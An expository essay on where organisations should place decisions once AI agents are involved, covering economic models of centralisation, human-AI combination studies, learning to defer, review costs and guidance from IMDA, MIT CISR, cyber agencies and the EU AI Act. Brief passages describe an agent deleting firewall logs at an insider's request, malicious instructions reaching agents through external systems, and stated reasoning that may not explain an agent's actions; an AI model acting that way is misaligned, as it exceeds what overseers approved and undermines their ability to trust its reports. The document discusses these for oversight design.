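Alonso and colleagues examine this problem in a firm with two divisions. Each manager knows their own division's conditions and cares more about its profits than about the other division's. The managers can say whatever they like without penalty, and nobody can check what they say. Economists call this cheap talk. The firm can fix in advance who makes each decision, but it cannot dictate how the decision-maker uses the managers' reports. In the decentralised version, the managers talk to each other and then each makes their own decision. In the centralised version, they report to headquarters, which makes both decisions to maximise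 total profit.

Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions and so shares more of each manager's interests than the other manager does. Headquarters can be better informed about local conditions than the managers, even though it observes nothing itself.

Headquarters' advantage in communication shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Headquarters then pays more attention to aligning the two decisions and less to what each manager reports. The managers know this, so they exaggerate more and their reports become less informative. If managers make their own decisions instead, each has more reason to listen to the other and less reason to exaggerate, because a mismatch would hurt them both badly. When coordination matters enough, the difference in the quality of communication disappears.

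Alonso and colleagues consider divisions that are equal in size and in their need for coordination, and that decide at the same time. They find that decentralisation always does better if the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned, even when coordination is extremely important. The common rule that tightly coupled decisions belong at the centre therefore leaves out how closely the managers' interests align. According to Alonso and colleagues, an independent headquarters should decide when the managers strongly favour their own divisions and the need for coordination is also large.

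Giving both decisions to one of the divisions can also make sense when that division has more private information than the other, the managers are only slightly biased and the need for coordination is large. In the storm, a depot with most of the damage in its district might set the starting time for itself and its neighbour.

Companies have tried both approaches. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that without a managerial hierarchy, a large business is little more than a federation of separate offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, left its division managers in charge and in 1923 set up a General Technical Committee where their engineers could exchange information. He recalled that the committee sometimes approved a new device or recommended a policy but more often passed on information. PepsiCo's executives let the heads of Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC decide whether to work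 together. Alonso and colleagues use these cases to show that coordination without a central decision-maker can work, but they also name companies, including Procter & Gamble, that centralised when they needed more coordination. The cases do not test the model, because nobody measured how far the managers' interests differed.

The model's result also depends on headquarters being unable to commit to a rule for using the reports it receives. Alonso and colleagues note that in theories where it can commit, a centralised organisation always does at least as well as a decentralised one. A software coordinator might come close to this. The control room could publish the exact formula by which it allocates crews, designed so that chiefs gain nothing by exaggerating. That would work only while everyone expected the operators to follow the formula. Once they began overriding it for the chief who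 complained loudest, chiefs would again gain by exaggerating.

The problem of different aims remains with dispatch agents. An organisation can give twelve agents the same instructions more easily than twelve chiefs, but if it scores each agent on how quickly its own depot restores power, it builds in the same bias. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh write that developers cannot fully specify what they want an AI system to pursue, just as a contract cannot cover every situation, so nobody can be sure what the system is optimising. Identical instructions are therefore not enough to make the agents a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. It would be safer to compare their reports with meter readings and what the crews later found.

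### Whether AI favours the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for local decisions in two ways. First, it turns knowledge that was hard to articulate into data that a company can copy and move. Hayek's shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive what stock to keep, but Walmart's head office now has detailed sales data from every shop. Second, AI lets a centre process more information than a single mind could grasp, which was the limit Hayek's argument concerned.

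Their model is about who should own a business's assets. Owners have more reason to make an effort that no contract can specify, such as a café manager's effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Let *λ* be the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of such effort, and *α* the share of its value that a manager could produce without headquarters. With two managers whose knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is better if *λ* exceeds 1 + 3*α*. If the knowledge cannot move, ownership by the managers is better.

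They then add a limit on how much headquarters can process. With *N* managers, of whom headquarters can handle *K*, central ownership is better if:

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With the twelve depots and an *α* of 0.5, if the control room can process information from only four depots, central direction is sure to be better than local decisions if it multiplies the value of effort by more than 4.8. If AI lets the control room process information from all twelve, the threshold falls to 1.6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central direction could also be better at lower values.

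Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that some forces still favour local decisions. People can still sense things that no system records, and machines do worse on rare cases with little data. Distance matters too, since radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and a rover there has to decide for itself. Laws may also require a person to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though local decisions may do better during periods of turbulence, such as a storm.

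Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could just as well decentralise decisions. Headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to put into words. In a restaurant chain, for example, it knows about marketing and supply, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI can move knowledge in either direction, a restaurant owner could use it to forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals do work that once took a department, and to spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did.

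Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they still expect the centre to have the advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. They disagree with Goldfarb partly about how interdependent decisions are, and partly about whether a network of well-equipped units can handle that interdependence without a central owner. Goldfarb's examples of such networks are online marketplaces, which provide payments and logistics while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions.

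Evidence that AI makes people on the spot more capable is easier to find than evidence that they can coordinate. Goldfarb cites a field experiment, now published as *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and co-authors, 2026), in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation challenge. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports executives saying that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, and that these teams are straining their companies by cutting across the work of legal, marketing and sales departments. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the two-depot model, in which a unit that gets better at its own work can still make choices that clash with everyone else's.

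The evidence for centralisation mostly predates current AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system run from headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had taken decision-making out of the stores. This is a clear case of technology moving decisions to the centre, but it is only one company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the decline of independent shops, whose share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. That shows that retail became more concentrated, but not that decisions within firms became more centralised, since a large chain can still let its store managers choose what to stock.

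In the two-depot model, the centre does better when *q*/*p*, its knowledge relative to the depots', exceeds the break-even share. Better sensors and analysis at headquarters raise *q*, and an AI agent that helps a crew chief raises *p*. If both rise by the same proportion, the better place for the decision does not change. To do better at choosing the next fault, the control room would have to know nearly everything the depots know, and AI will not easily close that gap while crews keep learning things that no sensor detects. Decisions about crew loans are more likely to move to the centre, because the break-even share is lower and much of the relevant information, such as queues and crew positions, is already in the dispatch system.

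### Fewer managers without more delegation

Cutting layers of management is weak evidence that AI is decentralising a company, though it is often taken as a sign of this, because the number of managers is a poor guide to who decides. Fortune (2026) reports that such changes are still far from mainstream and mostly limited to companies with advanced digital systems.

*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) describes two ways technology can reduce the number of managers a company needs. Some technologies, such as monitoring software, let each manager supervise more people. Others help staff sort out problems among themselves, so they need less supervision. Only the second kind reliably moves decisions away from managers.

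Gulati and colleagues tested the second kind of technology using data on 3,017 US public companies from 2010 to 2019. They studied Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen, shared planning tools in which colleagues divide up tasks and see each other's progress. They used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted the tools, and compared these with similar companies that had not. After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by 3.2%, mainly because the companies added other staff faster than managers. In advertisements for non-managers, terms linked to independent decisions rose by 5.2% and terms linked to working with peers by 7.2%.

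The companies chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, so something else about them may explain part of the change. Gulati and colleagues counted only the top two of four seniority levels as managers, which leaves out first-line supervisors such as crew chiefs. A job advertisement describes the person a company wants to hire, but someone else may make the decisions once that person starts. The data also end before companies began using AI agents. Even so, the findings show that technology can reduce the share of managers without concentrating decisions among those who remain.

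In a 2014 study that Gulati and colleagues discuss, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that workers had less autonomy in companies with intranets, which make it easier to ask a manager. Workers had more autonomy in companies with planning and design software, which makes it easier for them to find answers themselves.

"Beyond Automation: How AI Is Changing Management", an article by the same three researchers in the business school INSEAD's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, extends the distinction to AI. It uses the word "OrgTech" for technologies that, in INSEAD's description, change how organisations divide work, coordinate teams, allocate decisions, monitor performance and resolve exceptions. According to a summary by Neely (2026), in *Beyond automation*, vertical OrgTech gives managers better monitoring and decision support, while lateral OrgTech lets peers pass on information and settle dependencies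 among themselves. Both flatten the organisation chart, but only the lateral kind decentralises decisions. The researchers stress that the technology does not determine which of the two a company gets.

The storm network's dispatch agents could support either central or local decisions about crew loans. If every agent sends its depot's requests to the control room with a recommendation, one operator can decide loans for all twelve depots. If the agents instead show neighbouring chiefs each other's queues and record what the chiefs agree, the chiefs decide. Both versions would save operators about the same amount of time, so a business case based on hours saved would not favour either. Neely warns that in most organisations the choice falls to whoever configures the agent, usually a project team with a local problem to solve. He argues that the executive who approves how the organisation is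 run should make the choice, and that if peers decide among themselves, the organisation needs a written record of who is accountable, because it will have fewer managers to hold that responsibility.

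## Choosing a person, an AI system or both

Once an organisation has decided where a decision should be made, it has to choose whether a person, an AI system or both will make it. If each depot chooses which fault to handle next, for example, the crew chief or the dispatch agent could make that choice alone, or they could share it in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | In the storm | It works only if |
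|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The chief picks the next fault without seeing the agent's ranking | The chief has the information and the time |
| AI alone | The agent picks the fault and sends the crew | The depot can live with the agent's errors |
| AI advises | The agent suggests a fault and the chief picks | The chief can tell when the suggestion is wrong |
| AI acts, person reviews | The agent picks and someone checks its choice | The reviewer corrects more than they spoil |
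| AI passes on some cases | The agent picks in routine cases and leaves doubtful ones to the chief | The system recognises the cases the chief would decide better |

To choose among these, the organisation needs to know how well the chief and the agent each do alone on the same cases. It could give both the faults from the last storm and compare their choices with what the crews found. Measuring only whether chiefs do better with the agent than without it is not enough because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people can improve by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. It is then unclear why a person is involved, except for legal and ethical reasons.

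### When people take advice from AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

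Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat the people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team had used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

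The results also differed by task, with a loss (−0.27) for choosing from a fixed set of options and a gain (0.19) for creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave each side its own part of the task in advance, so the study is mainly evidence about AI systems advising people.

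Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure is based on 171 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models.

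Combining answers can work better than giving advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors' and AI systems' diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because doctors and AI systems made different errors, which cancelled out. A chief and an agent who both rely on the same fault report have less to gain from each other. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Alex Moehring says people overlook this overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggests training AI systems to concentrate on what their users are not already looking at.

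### Splitting the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared giving people an AI's advice with letting the AI decide some cases and people decide the rest. The researchers paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a 35-cent bonus for each correct answer. Participants could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

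In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. The researchers used their answers to work out *V*(*x*), the probability that a person gets a statement right when the AI's estimate is *x*. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide when this probability is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide otherwise. At an estimate of 50%, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. At estimates below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI.

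In September 2024, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The table gives the main results and a projection the researchers added in August 2026 for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search.

| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o | Projected with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | – |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
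| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, who see its estimate | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Splitting the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving people the AI's advice or leaving every case to the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate for their share of the cases made little difference, because an uncertain estimate gave them little useful information. When they did not see it, people and the AI together still got 74.7% of all the statements right.

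Participants made poor use of the advice mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to weight the AI's advice properly would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain, though this did little harm to their judgement. An earlier study found that radiologists instead judged their own knowledge soundly but gave the AI too little weight. A depot would need to know which of these biases its chiefs have before training them.

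With GPT-4o, the best policy sent 45.5% of statements to people. With Sol, it would send 13.9%, and people would add less than half a percentage point to what the AI achieves alone. This projection combines Sol's estimates with the 2024 participants' behaviour, so it assumes that people would respond to both models in the same way. Sol and the participants also had web access, but GPT-4o did not. Even with a better model, a crew chief would keep the advantage of local information unless the agent received that information too.

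### How a system learns to defer

A system can learn from past cases which decisions to leave to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the method for systems that sort cases into categories. A depot could use it to judge whether a truck can get down a given road:

1. The depot collects past cases. Each one records what the agent could see, what the chief said and whether the road was in fact passable.
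2. It trains two functions on them. A classifier answers the question, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the chief should answer.
3. Each new case goes to the rejector first. The rejector has only the agent's information, so it must predict whether the chief will be right without knowing everything the chief knows.
4. The chief gets the case if they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the chief's time is scarce, the expected benefit must also outweigh the cost of asking.

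Suppose half the cases are main roads and half are farm tracks. The classifier is right about 90% of the main roads and 60% of the tracks, and the chief is right about 85% of each. The classifier alone would score 75% and the chief alone 85%. If the classifier handles the main roads and the chief handles the tracks, together they score 87.5% and the chief judges half as many cases.

Training the classifier and rejector together can work better than training the classifier first and then sending each case to the classifier or the chief, whichever has the higher estimated chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier first can fail when it is too simple to handle every kind of case. The classifier is then less accurate on main roads because it is also trained to handle tracks, even though the chief will end up judging the tracks. If the depot trains the classifier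 and rejector together, the classifier can become more accurate on main roads at the expense of accuracy on tracks.

Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For the roads, the model gives scores to "passable", "blocked" and "defer" that add up to 1. Training rewards the correct answer in every past case, and also rewards "defer" if the chief was right. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right and *m* the probability that the chief is right. A perfectly trained model gives its best answer a score of *p*/(1 + *m*) and "defer" a score of *m*/(1 + *m*), so the higher score shows whether the model or the chief is more likely to be right.

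The method depends on a good record of the chief's judgement. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not cover missing expert answers, changes in how experts behave or limits on their availability. All three could happen in a storm, for example when a relief chief takes over or several questions arrive at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes such congestion in the learning problem.

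Agarwal and colleagues add that people's accuracy depends on which cases they receive and what the AI tells them about those cases. Participants who did not see the AI's estimates correctly judged 61% of the statements that the AI rated as probably false. Those who received a rough signal that a statement was probably false were right 73% of the time. A rule trained only on unaided answers would have underestimated how accurate people were with the signal.

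The depot can test its rule by recording the agent's answer even when the chief decides, then comparing both answers with the outcome. If it has only the chief's answers for those cases, it can compare cases just on either side of the cut-off, as Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. These cases should be much alike except for who decided them, but the depot will learn little about cases far from the cut-off. Chiefs can also grade a sample of the agent's answers before the agent acts on any. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) works out how much expert grading is enough to automate safely and gives a lower bound on the effort needed.

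### When review is worth the cost

A depot could instead let the agent decide every case and have a person check the results. A reviewer can correct a wrong decision, but can also replace a right one with a wrong one. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, *s* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Review pays if:

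*L*[*er* − (1 − *e*)*s*] > *c*

Suppose the agent gets 4% of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, makes 1% of the correct decisions wrong and costs £8 per decision. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 24 of the 40 errors and adds 9.6 new ones, a net gain of 14.4 correct decisions for £8,000. Review therefore saves money if a wrong decision costs more than about £556. If the reviewer is tired and corrects only 20% of the errors, they fix 8 and add 9.6, so review would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

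Improving the agent can have the same effect. Even free review helps only if the agent's error rate, *e*, is greater than *s*/(*r* + *s*), which is 1.6% for the first reviewer. If a new model lowers *e* to 1%, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, makes the results worse.

Reviewing only selected decisions can make review worthwhile again. Suppose the agent flags a tenth of its decisions as doubtful and gets 22% of those wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 4%. If the reviewer is equally good at reviewing both kinds, reviewing a flagged decision is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than £64, compared with about £3,600 for any other decision.

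The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, but in switching their costs are very different. Wrongly turning a line on can kill someone, while wrongly keeping it off makes customers wait. Suppose the first mistake costs £1 million and the second £500, and the agent would wrongly turn on one line in every thousand. A reviewer who catches only 20% of those errors prevents an average loss of £200 per decision. If they also hold up 1% of the safe switchings, that costs about £5 per decision. Review is then well worth £8, even though this reviewer adds far more mistakes than they correct.

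Ordinary logs do not show *r*, because nobody records an error that both the agent and the reviewer miss. The control room could measure *r* and *s* by mixing old decisions into the review queue, some known to be right and others known to be wrong. Where rules require a person's approval, these figures would show whether the approver needs more time or better information.

### Who should come last

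If several people or systems check a decision in turn, their order affects the result. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models a chain in which each decider can correct existing errors and introduce new ones. Zhong rates deciders by how well they correct errors relative to how many new ones they make, and finds that those with higher ratings should come later.

Suppose 10% of draft repair plans contain an error. A checking program corrects 80% of the errors (*r*) but spoils 4% of the good plans (*s*), while a crew chief corrects 60% and spoils 1%. The program corrects more errors, but its *r*/*s* is 20 and the chief's is 60.

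| Order | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Program, then chief | 5.6% wrong | 3.2% wrong |
| Chief, then program | 4.9% wrong | 4.8% wrong |

When the program goes last, nobody is left to correct the errors it adds. In the better order, the chief decides last, but the program still removes more errors than the chief does. Zhong likewise finds that the last decider may not reduce errors the most, because its main job is to avoid adding new ones.

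In the model, either a person or an AI system can take the last place. Zhong concludes that newer AI is more likely to belong there because of its generative abilities. Putting it there saves human effort but risks letting through something the AI has made up. The model also predicts that people early in a chain make less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while people near the end work harder and concentrate on not adding any. A chief's *r* and *s* could therefore change if the depot moved the chief to another place in the chain.

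Commonly, AI searches widely and a person then judges, but researchers have rarely compared this order with the alternatives, according to *When Should AI Follow?* (2025). A depot could compare this order with an alternative on old repair plans before choosing between them.

### Dividing up reasoning, memory and attention

A person and an AI system can also divide the work that leads to an answer, rather than compete to answer the same question. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues call a team complementary if it does better than people alone or AI alone. Their framework divides a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention.

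In reasoning, the AI checks for consistency, points out hidden assumptions and argues against the favoured option. People weigh competing values and take responsibility for the choice. For example, the AI might point out that a chief's plan leaves a care home without power for a second night, and the chief would decide whether another repair is important enough to justify that.

A team's memory includes knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. AI can retrieve past decisions and keep track of people's expertise, but it can also present outdated or invented information as fact. People check this information and add know-how that nobody has written down. For example, an AI agent could find the last three faults on a line and the name of the technician who repaired them, and the technician could explain why the repairs did not last.

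For tasks that require sustained attention, AI monitors large streams of data without tiring, while people are better at noticing unusual signals that make sense only in context. People may stop watching if they rely on the AI too much, so Gonzalez and colleagues recommend alerts that explain why something is worth checking. The framework also covers governance, where people design the division of labour and the escalation paths, and AI keeps the records and ensures that steps happen in order. In lending, for example, an AI system could score every application while loan officers decide the borderline ones and tell applicants the result.

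Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* quotes Anita Williams Woolley, one of the framework's creators. She wants organisations to ask how AI can extend what people notice, remember and work out, instead of treating the issue as "humans versus AI".

The framework is more useful as a checklist for dividing a job than as a prediction that the team will do better. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes. They expect large gains in classification and diagnosis under uncertainty, where people and AI make different errors. The medical study supports this, but the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss when people chose from fixed options. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend showing people the AI's confidence and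 reasons. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

### Reasons for keeping a person besides accuracy

An organisation may want a person to decide even if the AI makes fewer mistakes, for reasons of legitimacy and accountability. People affected by a decision may accept it only from someone entitled to make it, especially if it trades one group's interests against another's. Gonzalez and colleagues also argue that AI can enforce rules and keep detailed records but cannot bear responsibility for harm, so people should set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions.

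Contestability means that someone who objects to a decision can have it reconsidered. A customer whose street keeps dropping down the repair list needs to reach someone who can find out why and change the order. Retained skill matters because the dispatch agent may fail during a storm, and chiefs who have not chosen a repair order for two years may then do it badly.

An obvious objection is that having a person involved does not by itself achieve any of this. Suppose a chief has ten seconds to approve each of the agent's choices and cannot see the faults it rejected. The public then gets a signature with no human judgement behind it. The chief may take the blame for an error they had no real chance of catching, while whoever set the ten-second limit escapes blame. The chief also cannot explain the choice to an angry customer, and gets no practice at choosing by pressing "approve".

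This is an argument against token approval, and the four reasons still apply. They require different arrangements, some of which do not need a person in every decision. For legitimacy, elected or appointed officials could decide whether hospitals come before homes, and the agent could apply that priority to each fault. For accountability, the company could name the manager who authorised the agent and give that manager the power to restrict or stop it. Contestability requires someone with the time, records and authority to reverse a decision, but only for the cases that people dispute.

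Chiefs can keep their skills only by practising, so they would have to make some choices without help, which can lead to more mistakes. At the rates projected for fact-checking, moving a random tenth of the cases from the AI to unaided people would lower overall accuracy by about 1.75 percentage points. The depot could reduce the harm by having chiefs practise on old cases or on quiet days, as long as the cases were hard enough to prepare them for a storm.

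## What published guidance says about where decisions should sit

Governments, regulators and researchers have published advice on which decisions an organisation can hand to AI systems. Most of it concerns how much a system may do without a person's approval. Of the main documents, only NATO's model of command and control directly addresses whether a decision should be made locally, such as at a depot, or centrally, such as in a control room.

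### Scoring the risk of a task

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for AI agents in May 2026 and updated it in June. It treats the risk of giving a task to an agent as a combination of impact (how much harm a failure would do) and likelihood. The table lists the framework's factors, with examples from the storm network.

| Factor | Affects | In the storm |
|---|---|---|
| How much error the work can tolerate | Impact | A poor repair order delays customers, but a wrong switching decision can kill |
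| Access to sensitive data | Impact | A list of customers who rely on medical equipment at home |
| Access to external systems | Both | Messages to and from a contractor's booking system |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Only reading the network map, or also operating switches |
| Reversibility | Impact | Recalling a crew is possible; recalling a public warning is not |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure, or planning every step |
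| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Condensing one fault report, or planning a night's repairs |
| An outside supplier | Likelihood | An agent whose workings the depot cannot inspect |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Twelve agents that negotiate loans with each other |

Access to external systems counts twice because the agent can leak data to those systems or overload them, and outsiders can use them to send the agent malicious instructions. IMDA gives no weights for the factors, so two teams could score the same agent differently. IMDA also notes that fixed, rule-based software suits some tasks better than an agent does.

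One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, turned such factors into a rule. Before replacing its own system for internal IT requests with an AI agent, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type of ticket in one of three tiers.

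| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent proposes a fix and the user confirms it, without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer must approve the fix |
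| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work without the agent |

Of every 1,000 tickets, 400 still need an engineer. If an engineer took 20 minutes to handle any ticket alone and 5 minutes to check the agent's diagnosis, the engineers' work would fall from 333 hours to 58. The real saving is probably smaller, because a software release takes longer than a password reset.

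The first tier depends heavily on the claim that every action in it is reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but that does not undo what an impostor did with the account in the meantime. The boundary between tiers is also unclear in places. Granting an access request is in tier 1 and changing permissions is in tier 3, yet granting access also changes what someone is permitted to open.

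Dayos audits a cross-section of tier 1 tickets biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores. IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted, so the auditor would learn more by also checking what happened to the user. According to IMDA, the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences. The case study includes no error rates or cut-off scores, so readers cannot tell from it whether Dayos drew the boundaries in the right places. The 60/30/10 split reflects the tickets Dayos receives and is not a target for other organisations.

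The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, classifies agents rather than decisions. It assigns each agent one of five levels of agency, taking account of the agent's permissions, its data and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the top a review by the company's systems architects. MSD has fewer things to classify this way, but a single level would suit the storm's dispatch agent badly if that agent both ranked faults and operated switches.

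### When the data do not settle the answer

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, presents an AI Decision Matrix that sorts decisions by risk and ambiguity. Ambiguity, which IMDA's factors don't include, is how far the data leave the answer open. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

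| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Picking out customers for a marketing campaign | AI does most of the work, and a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | AI acts within strict limits, and people monitor it and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting ideas for a campaign | AI generates options, and people judge and revise them |
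| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Executives lead, and AI analyses data and recommends |

MIT CISR also divides each decision into framing, acting and learning. In the storm, framing includes deciding whether hospitals come before homes, acting means picking a fault and sending a crew, and learning means checking the choice against what the crew found. An organisation can leave framing to people and acting to AI. At One NZ, for example, leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that rule to decide which customer interactions to automate.

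A decision can move between types. Choosing which fault to repair next is routine if the dispatch agent has all the relevant information, but ambiguous if only the crew chief knows that the bridge is under water. Entering the chief's radio report into the system would make the decision routine again. Decisions can also become riskier as an organisation gains confidence. One NZ's marketers began by having AI write campaign content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR counts this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions and says it raises new questions about who is accountable.

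### Which actions wait for a person

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow once an organisation has many of them. It therefore recommends checkpoints, where the agent must wait for approval, before four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.
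- Unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain price.

For a simple action, the person can just approve or reject. For a complicated one, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the agent's plan, and for a high-risk one, requiring a written justification.

Checkpoints can treat actions of the same type differently. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval in each session before it edits them. Users can give lasting approval to a command they run often, but the assistant asks again if a later command looks similar and does something suspicious. A depot could similarly let the agent choose between faults on its own and have it ask the chief only when it passes over one affecting a hospital.

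IMDA also suggests that agents should not act when their supervisors are unreachable. This is a sensible default for switching a line on, since customers can wait. It would be dangerous if someone were touching the line and it had to be switched off, and it would leave crews idle whenever a chief lost radio contact. Each entry in the inventory therefore needs its own default.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give stricter advice. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest looking for other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value.

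The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, and they want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. One of their hypothetical scenarios shows why the agent should not decide this. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If the designers had marked log deletion as needing approval, a person would have seen the request first.

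The agencies recommend that an agent also stop and escalate when it is uncertain. The agent can add pauses to those the designers chose, but it cannot remove any, so the designers' pauses still apply when it is confident but wrong.

Rules for high-impact actions still matter when agents are restricted to low-risk tasks, because an agent can reach a dangerous action in the course of an ordinary task, as in the patching scenario. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high stakes they want a person's approval as well. Approval by several copies of one model would add little protection, since the copies share its flaws.

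The agencies and MIT CISR disagree most about decisions that have a clear answer but serious consequences if wrong. MIT CISR would let AI make these decisions within strict limits, because checking each one may slow the work without improving it. The agencies would have a person approve each high-impact action because, they say, security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature.

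### What the law and military policy require

The EU's AI Act is law, and its Article 14 sets out what human oversight of high-risk AI systems must make possible. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
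- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
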